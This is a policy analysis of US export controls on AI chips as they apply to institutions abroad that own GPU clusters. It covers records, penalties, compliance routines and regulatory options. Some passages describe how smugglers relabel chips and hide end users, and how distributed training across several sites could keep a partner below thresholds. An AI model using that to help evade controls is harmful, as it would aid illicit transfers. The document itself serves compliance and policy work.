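Export licenses don't automatically pass to a new owner, and the holder needs BIS's written approval to transfer one. The buyer may also inherit liability for earlier violations, because BIS has pursued acquirers for a seller's past exports since a 2002 case against the chemical company Sigma-Aldrich. A company buying a hospital should therefore check the hospital's GPUs against its purchase and resale records before signing.

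The institution should also screen its new shareholders against both the Entity List and the Military End-User List. The suspended affiliates rule covers owners on either list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025).

### How long to keep records

The EAR require parties to keep export records for five years. The period starts at the original export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. If the Singapore bank receives a server in 2027 and lawfully resells it in 2031, it should keep the records until 2036. If BIS asks for a record before then, the bank needs BIS's permission to destroy it, even after the five years end.

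BIS amended the record-keeping part of the EAR, Part 762, in its November 2026 rule. An institution should check that part for any special requirements, particularly if it files exclusion reports.

The five-year requirement covers contracts, invoices, shipping papers and correspondence about the transaction. Raw GPU logs are a harder case because they may contain confidential data that the institution would rather delete. A monthly summary of each outside organization's peak GPU use is much smaller, contains no patient or client data, and is more useful for showing that the organization stayed below the threshold.

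The hospital in Ohio didn't take part in an export when it bought its GPUs, so it may have no legal duty to keep export records yet. It should keep the GPUs' invoices and export classifications anyway, because it will need them if it ever ships a server abroad.

### Penalties

BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing that anyone meant to break the rules. The Compute Law Blog gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation, but the statute allows twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. A violation involving a $300,000 eight-GPU H200 server could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $600,000.

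A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A hospital is unlikely to be prosecuted for misreading an ownership chart, but an employee who hides a Chinese tenant's name from the compliance office could be.

BIS can also cut off a foreign company's access to US goods even if the company hasn't violated the EAR. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* explains that BIS may add a foreign party to the Entity List for training AI models for D:5 companies if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The company might then struggle to buy ordinary servers and software.

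Voluntarily reporting a violation usually reduces the civil penalty substantially. An institution that finds a possible violation should preserve the records, pause the activity and call a lawyer before it moves or sells the hardware.

### Two recent cases

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in the $160 million case involving H100s and H200s. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export the GPUs using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

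A hospital is most likely to encounter a scheme like this when it sells old equipment, because smugglers need chips from sellers that nobody suspects. It should be wary of a buyer who asks it to remove labels, describe GPUs as general computer parts or ship to a warehouse without naming the final user. Listing serial numbers on the sales contract would also help investigators trace a machine that later turns up in China.

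The second case involved chip design tools rather than AI chips, but it is more relevant to what an institution's own staff may know. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a US company that makes those tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying hardware and software to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Cadence employees in China knew that a customer with a different name was really the university, and a sales manager there told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters.

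A university sharing its cluster could make the same mistake on a small scale. Its chemistry department might know that a partner is a restricted institute under another English name, while the compliance office screens only that name. The access list should include each organization's name in its original script, and the person who proposed the partnership should confirm who the partner is.

### A routine for an institution with one cluster

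A hospital or bank with one cluster needs one named person with the authority to delay a shipment or refuse a login, and a deputy for when that person is away, rather than an export department. The head of IT security may be a good choice, because the security team already approves accounts. The head of research is a worse choice if they are rewarded for attracting partners.

That person keeps an asset register with each server's model, GPU serial numbers, ECCN, TPP, location and supplier. The register should also record any license conditions and promises the institution made to the seller about how it would use the server. The purchasing or facilities team updates the register whenever a server arrives, moves or leaves.

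The access list includes every outside organization that can use the cluster, along with its headquarters, ultimate parent and maximum number of GPUs. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recommends that sellers identify a buyer's parent and headquarters before shipping advanced chips, and a cluster owner can ask the same questions before opening an account. An individual user's employer matters more than their nationality, unless the user will receive controlled technology.

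Before any change of use, the person proposing it answers a short set of questions:

1. Will hardware leave the building or pass to someone else?
2. Will an outside organization use the GPUs or direct work on them?
3. Who is its ultimate parent, and is either company on a US restricted list?
4. How many GPUs could all D:5 entities use together after the change?
5. Will anyone receive confidential technical documents or source code?
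6. Does a license or a promise to the seller limit the new use?

The named person can approve the change the same day if the first five answers show no outside user, transfer or controlled information, and the sixth shows no limit. A switch from reading X-rays to reading CT scans, for example, shouldn't need a lawyer's review.

Contracts can make much of this easier. A repair vendor should promise to name the country where it will do the work, return or destroy each part, and not forward hardware elsewhere without consent. A tenant should promise:

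- to disclose its owners and give notice before they change
- to stay within a fixed GPU limit
- not to sublet its access
- not to do work for military, weapons or restricted users
- to let the institution suspend access and check compliance

Without the ban on subletting, the institution couldn't tell who was using the tenant's account. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS's January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires similar screening of remote users.

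A review every six months is probably enough for a cluster without tenants. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required approved data centers to report that often. The reviewer matches a sample of serial numbers to the register, removes old accounts and asks departments about new partners. If the cluster has tenants, someone should check peak GPU use monthly.

### The Singapore bank takes a tenant

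Suppose the bank has spare capacity and wants to rent 300 of its 1,024 H200s to a fintech company in Singapore for fraud detection. The company's ownership chart shows that its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, so the company is a D:5 entity even though its staff and office are in Singapore.

The named person first screens the company and its owners against the US restricted lists. A match stops the deal until a lawyer reviews it. The person also asks what models the company will train, because the older controls on weapons and military-intelligence work apply regardless of size.

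The 300 GPUs have an aggregate TPP of 4,749,600, about 40 percent of the threshold. The Shanghai branch's use doesn't count. The bank would exceed the threshold only if BIS counted everything installed at the two linked sites, and it can remove that risk by disconnecting the sites and keeping the tenant at one of them. The bank could then no longer share work between sites, but it should be able to afford that, since a tenant using all 300 GPUs for a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour would pay about $6.6 million.

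The bank also has to avoid making the tenant the end user of the hardware. An in-country transfer of any quantity to this company would need a license. Ordinary remote access below 12,000,000 TPP shouldn't count as such a transfer, because the threshold would have little purpose if it did. Giving the tenant its own locked racks and full control of the machines would be much riskier. The bank should keep physical control, run the scheduler and limit the tenant to submitting jobs. If the tenant insists on dedicated racks, the bank should ask BIS for an advisory opinion before agreeing.

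If the bank told its supplier that only the bank would use the GPUs, it should resolve this with the supplier before the tenant starts. Singapore also limits the non-banking business that banks may run, so the bank should ask its regulator whether it can rent out computing power.

If these checks succeed, the bank can sign the contract without a license under the remote access rule. The bank then sets a hard limit of 300 GPUs and creates the tenant's accounts. It keeps the ownership chart, screening results, calculation and approval in one file. If the tenancy ends in December 2029, the bank keeps that file until at least December 2034.

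Later changes need the same check. If the tenant asks for 800 H200s for two weeks to retrain its model, its access would exceed the threshold, so the bank would need a license before agreeing. If the bank replaces the tenant's 300 H200s with B200s, the total becomes 10.8 million and stays below the threshold. With B300s, the total becomes about 16.2 million, which exceeds the threshold, so the bank would need a license even though the tenant never requested the upgrade. The bank's purchasing team therefore has to check the access list before it orders new GPUs.

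## Choosing how the rules should treat owners: exempt, register or license

US rules treat an institution's own computing in two different ways. A bank in Frankfurt can run 10,000 H200s for itself without a license, but a hospital in São Paulo needs a license to buy one server. If BIS wanted a consistent policy for owner-operators abroad, it would have three main options.

The US government could exempt institutions that sign a statement saying they use their chips only for themselves. It could let institutions buy freely but, once their hardware passes a certain size, make them register and report its location and any outside users. Or it could treat them as strictly as cloud providers, requiring them to get a license for each purchase and screen users afterwards.

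| | Exempt own use | Register above a size | License like a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | Little, though a false statement becomes punishable | Large clusters whose owners move, sell or lend them | Small clusters too, and before delivery |
| Cost to a hospital buying one server | A signed form | Nothing, if the limit is well above one server | Legal fees and months of waiting |
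| Whether BIS can check it | Barely, because BIS wouldn't know who the owners are | Partly, by visiting a sample of registered sites | In principle, but BIS has too few inspectors |
| What buyers might do instead | Smugglers pose as hospitals | Owners split clusters to stay under the limit | Rent from a cloud, or buy Chinese chips |

All three designs assume that BIS keeps the headquarters test, so the Beijing bank's London branch would need a license for its 64 H200s under any of them. For other owners, the choice among the designs depends mainly on how much harm someone could do with a cluster of the size institutions own.

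### How long an institution would need to train a large model

Regulators often measure AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose an institution had 760 H200s, just enough to exceed the remote access rule's threshold. Each can perform up to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might reach 40 percent of that peak.

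760 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) = 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.5 years

The GPUs would be obsolete long before they finished. Training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve the time.

If a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ operations, BIS could ignore almost every hospital and bank. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company has proposed since June that regulation of large AI developers should start at 10²⁵ operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That proposal isn't about export controls, but a tenfold lower figure changes the result for owners considerably:

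| Cluster | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| London branch, 64 H200s | 125 years | 12.5 years |
| US hospital system, 256 H200s | 31 years | 3.1 years |
| 760 H200s | 10.5 years | 13 months |
| Singapore bank, 1,024 H200s | 7.8 years | 9 months |
| A drug company with 1,000 B300s | 3.5 years | 4 months |

The disclosure covers "most" Claude models, which may not include the strongest. backslashN (2026) called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also has methods and staff that a hospital doesn't, so a hospital using the same number of operations wouldn't get the same model.

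But those methods spread. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued and the owner of the 760 H200s kept up with it, the job that takes 10.5 years today would take 21 months if started a year from now, and three and a half months if started two years from now.

By then the resulting model would be two years behind the best. A model that old matters little if BIS is worried about China taking the lead in AI. But if BIS is worried about models reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a weapon, a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP allows more capable models every year.

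An owner can also download an existing model and train it further instead of starting from nothing. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did almost equally well on the measure of their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. Later training on tasks can evidently add a good deal. How much computing those later stages took isn't public, so these scores give reason to doubt the ten-year figure but don't provide a new one.

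### Combining clusters in different cities

In ordinary training, GPUs exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains a full copy of the model for hundreds of steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average their changes, update their copies and start again. In an experiment with eight groups of processors, the method matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication.

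This makes ordinary institutional networks fast enough. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each site sends one byte per parameter, sending the resulting 100 gigabytes takes 80 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Sites that do this once an hour lose about 2 percent of their time.

In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,700 of 10²⁶. A year later Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the largest runs of this kind were about a thousand times smaller than the leading companies' runs but had been growing about twentyfold a year. The method works, but by then nobody had shown that it works at a size that would worry BIS.

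A group of institutions would need about 16,000 H200s to perform 10²⁶ operations in six months, or about 1,600 to perform 10²⁵. Reaching 16,000 would take 63 hospital systems like the one in Ohio, all lending every GPU they own, and someone would probably notice. Reaching 1,600 would take seven such hospital systems, or two banks like the one in Singapore.

The owners don't need to conspire, because the partner can combine their computing power itself. In the earlier example, the Chinese company stays under the threshold by using 700 H200s at each of three unconnected universities. Together, those 2,100 GPUs could perform 10²⁵ operations in under five months if the distance between the sites didn't slow them down.

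The three universities probably wouldn't count as linked data centers under Morrison Foerster's description. They would exchange model updates once an hour, but they don't share a scheduler or balance workloads. An exemption would leave BIS unaware of the arrangement, while a register of outside users would list the same company at all three universities.

### Running a model takes far less hardware

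The remote access rule is also aimed at running advanced models, and the ten-year calculation has no bearing on that.

An eight-GPU H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and leave 128 gigabytes for running it. Each of the US hospital system's 32 servers could therefore run its own copy of such a model after somebody else had trained it.

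The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives some idea of what a copy can do. One test is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers let it use at least 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each of the 32 servers produced 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster could make about 180 attempts of that length a day. Many might fail, because the models that passed may be better than any that a hospital's borrower could download.

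A cluster can be too small to matter for training models, but even a small one matters for running them, because half as many servers do half as much work. This weakens the case for a complete exemption. It adds little support for requiring every small buyer to get a license, though, because a Chinese company that needs 32 servers has easier ways to get them than borrowing a hospital's.

### How much institutional chips could add

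BIS would get more security from almost any change to its treatment of US clouds than from licensing hospitals abroad. Rogelberg cites an estimate that ByteDance will be renting about 60,000 top Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of 2026, and the remote access rule doesn't restrict those rentals. At 36,000 TPP per B200, the chips total 2.16 billion TPP, as much as 533 hospital systems with 256 H200s each. Even the low end of the estimate, 10,000 chips, would match 89 such systems.

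Their owners also have a lot to lose. A bank that lies about its hardware risks its relationship with its supervisor and, in a serious case, its banking license. Supervisors don't normally check who uses a GPU, but the threat of losing a license deters a bank more than a fine deters a new company.

The better argument for covering these institutions is that smugglers would falsely claim an exemption. If a buyer could avoid a license by stating that it was a clinic and would use the servers itself, smugglers would set up clinics to qualify. The rescinded low-quantity exception had the same weakness.

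BIS could make an exemption harder to claim falsely by tying it to a record sellers can look up, such as a banking license or a hospital's entry in a government register. That would work for most of the institutions discussed here, but less well for a young drug-discovery company, which might own more GPUs than any hospital in its city without having such a license or registration.

A real hospital can also misuse its chips. It might lend them to a partner or sell them when money runs short, and an administrator might secretly rent them out at night. No such case appears to have reached court, but an exemption would remove most of the records that might reveal one.

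### What strict licensing would cost, and where buyers would go

Preparing a license application costs about the same for one server as for a hundred. If staff time and legal advice came to $15,000, that would be 5 percent of the price of a $300,000 server but only 0.04 percent of an order for 128 of them. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the expense for a small buyer such as a hospital, which often has to spend its equipment budget within the year.

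The hospital in São Paulo would need permission to buy H200s, but it can easily rent them from a US cloud company, which can bring them into Brazil without a license if the sender reports the shipment. BIS might welcome this, since a US company would hold the hardware and could cut off a suspicious user. But the hospital would give up the privacy and independence that made it want its own machines, and the Brazilian government may not like its hospitals depending on foreign providers because of a US rule.

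Buying Chinese chips to avoid the US rules is riskier than it looks. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend processors could violate the EAR, because their makers had probably used US technology without a license. A bank in Singapore that clears dollar payments would take that warning seriously, but a public hospital in Jakarta with no American business might not, especially if the Chinese supplier offered to deliver within a month and install the system. Nobody seems to know how many buyers would switch. Each one that did would be outside US control altogether, which would be worse for BIS than an honest hospital owning an H200 without a license.

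### The case for a register

Registration above a size limit looks like the best of the three designs, with an exemption for smaller owners who can show a license or an entry in a public register. A hospital with one server and such a license or entry would not have to register, but BIS would learn where the larger clusters are and who else uses them. Supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to D:5 entities would still need a license.

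The registration limit should be well below 12,000,000 TPP, or the three universities with 700 H200s each would not have to register. At 4,000,000 TPP, an owner would have to register at 253 H200s. The Singapore bank would register its 1,024, while a clinic with a few servers would only sign a statement. The limit should apply to everything installed, because that is the only figure an inspector can check by walking through the room.

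A dishonest owner won't register, so BIS would need sales reports to compare with the register. It already requires monthly reports on shipments under the US-company exclusion. If sellers had to report all controlled chips sold to owner-operators, an unregistered buyer of 500 GPUs would stand out. Some buyers would split their orders between two subsidiaries to stay below the limit, so BIS would have to add up purchases by ultimate parent company.

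Registration has two drawbacks. It doesn't stop anyone from moving hardware, and by the time BIS noticed that a buyer had stopped answering letters, the servers could be in Shenzhen. A list of valuable hardware with addresses would also be useful to thieves, so BIS shouldn't publish it, although it publishes the locations of approved data centers. Licensing would be safer in a country whose government refuses to let BIS visit, because nobody could check what owners had registered.

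In September 2024, BIS proposed a register under which US companies would report every quarter on very large training runs and computing clusters. The duty would have applied to anyone who possessed such a cluster, including owners who didn't rent it out. But the threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,000 H200s even at their 8-bit speed, and BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report. The proposal rested on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

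### The 2024 customer-identification proposal

Most other proposals are designed to regulate cloud providers, and whether they also cover owners is almost incidental. BIS's January 2024 proposal on customer identification covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service" and their foreign resellers. The providers would have had to check customers' identities and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

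The proposal defined the service as a product that offers a consumer processing, storage, networks or similar resources, on which the consumer can run software of its choice. The proposal would not cover a hospital that computes only for itself, because the hospital offers no such product. It also would not cover the Singapore bank, which is neither a US provider nor a reseller.

An American university that shared its cluster could have fallen under the definition even if it charged nothing, because the definition included "complimentary" offerings. If the university gave a laboratory in Seoul an account that let the laboratory run its own code, the university would arguably have been a provider and would have had to verify the laboratory's identity. The university would have had a better case for falling outside the definition if the laboratory could use only one fixed program, such as a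 tool for reading scans.

BIS took comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024 and doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal was based on two executive orders. The one behind the reports on AI training was revoked in January 2025. The other, from January 2021, concerns identity checks, so BIS could revive that part of the proposal more easily.

A newer bill also leaves owners out. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would give cloud providers legal protection when they voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A bank that noticed a research partner using the bank's cluster suspiciously might want the same protection for reporting it.

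### The Remote Access Security Act

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* instead focuses on the user, defining remote access as access to an item under US jurisdiction "by a foreign person through a network connection" from somewhere other than where the item is. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

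That definition doesn't require a cloud provider, a customer or a payment. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* gives software and infrastructure services as examples, but an owner-operator's cluster fits the wording just as well. If a radiologist in Lyon logs in to the hospital system's GPUs in Ohio, a foreign person is reaching a US item over a network. Read literally, the definition even covers the Singapore bank's employees using the bank's own servers from an office across town.

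The bill would therefore give BIS power over owners in cases where § 744.24 gives it none, including when the chips stay in Ohio. Owners would have no duties under the bill until BIS wrote regulations. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval. The effect on owners would depend on whether the regulations exempted internal use, which the bill doesn't require.

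FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues for the bill. The advocacy group said in June that BIS had no authority to require a license when Chinese companies train models on chips they access remotely. BIS has since found a way to require one for chips abroad, by treating the supply of computing power as a use of the chip, but the group's argument still applies to chips in the United States. The group also says that closing the gap requires cloud providers to check their customers' identities, but the House text does not require this.

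The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it there. David McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, lead a separate Senate version.

Supporters of other chip bills have used the annual defense bill to get around such delays. The House version includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which doesn't mention the Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate hasn't passed that act when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

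### What institutions could tell BIS by January 19

BIS is accepting comments on the remote access rule (docket BIS-2026-0628) until January 19, 2027. As of early December 2026, no bank, hospital or university association appears to have published one. CSET commented on the 2023 chip rules, but it was writing about policy toward China, not as an owner of GPUs.

The silence is unsurprising. A US hospital needs no license for its chips, so its association has little reason to read a rule about data centers abroad. The hospital in São Paulo has a reason to read it, but probably has no one who follows the Federal Register. Chipmakers and cloud companies have lawyers who do. If only those companies comment, BIS will hear mainly about the problems of selling chips and computing power.

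Comments from owners could be most useful on a few definitions:

- **"Data center"**: whether the term includes a machine room that serves only its owner, or a closet with one server.
- **"To or for"**: whether an institution supplies computing power when it works on a joint study with a Chinese university, or when its own subsidiary in Shanghai logs in.
- **The 12,000,000 TPP threshold**: whether owners should count the GPUs that are installed, the ones an outside user can reach or the ones it actually uses.
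- **"Linked data centers"**: whether a backup site counts, and whether separate institutions become linked when a shared partner trains one model across them.
- **"Ultimate parent company"**: how the term applies to universities, public hospitals and joint ventures with equal owners.

An owner that wants an exemption should propose wording for it. That wording could start from a description by INCOMPAS (2024), a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies. In comments to another Commerce Department agency, INCOMPAS described enterprise data centers as "fully company-owned and used to process internal data", and distinguished them from sites where companies rent space and from cloud companies' huge data centers.

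That description is too narrow for BIS's purposes. A bank that keeps its own servers in a rented hall would not meet it, even though the bank controls the chips as firmly as it would in its own building. A university that lends 20 GPUs to a neighboring hospital for a week would not meet it either.

A workable definition would depend on who owns the chips and who directs the work, with a small allowance for outside users. The allowance should be a fixed amount of TPP rather than a percentage, because a percentage grows with the cluster. Five percent of the Singapore bank's GPUs is 51, but 5 percent of a 20,000-GPU cluster is 1,000, enough to exceed the threshold in the remote access rule.

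Institutions that don't want to publish details of their clusters can send BIS confidential comments if they explain the legal basis for confidentiality and also file a public version. A bank could use this to show BIS how its two sites are connected without making that information public. The confidential file's name must begin with "BC" and the public one's with "P".

BIS doesn't have to change anything in response, since the rule is already in force. It may also be unable to change the rule on its own, because the BIS announcement describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Banks deal with the Treasury regularly, so their associations would be wise to send it a copy. Hospitals and universities have less access to the Treasury, so a specific example in the public docket is more important for them, giving one server, its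 price, the license it needed and how long the patients waited.
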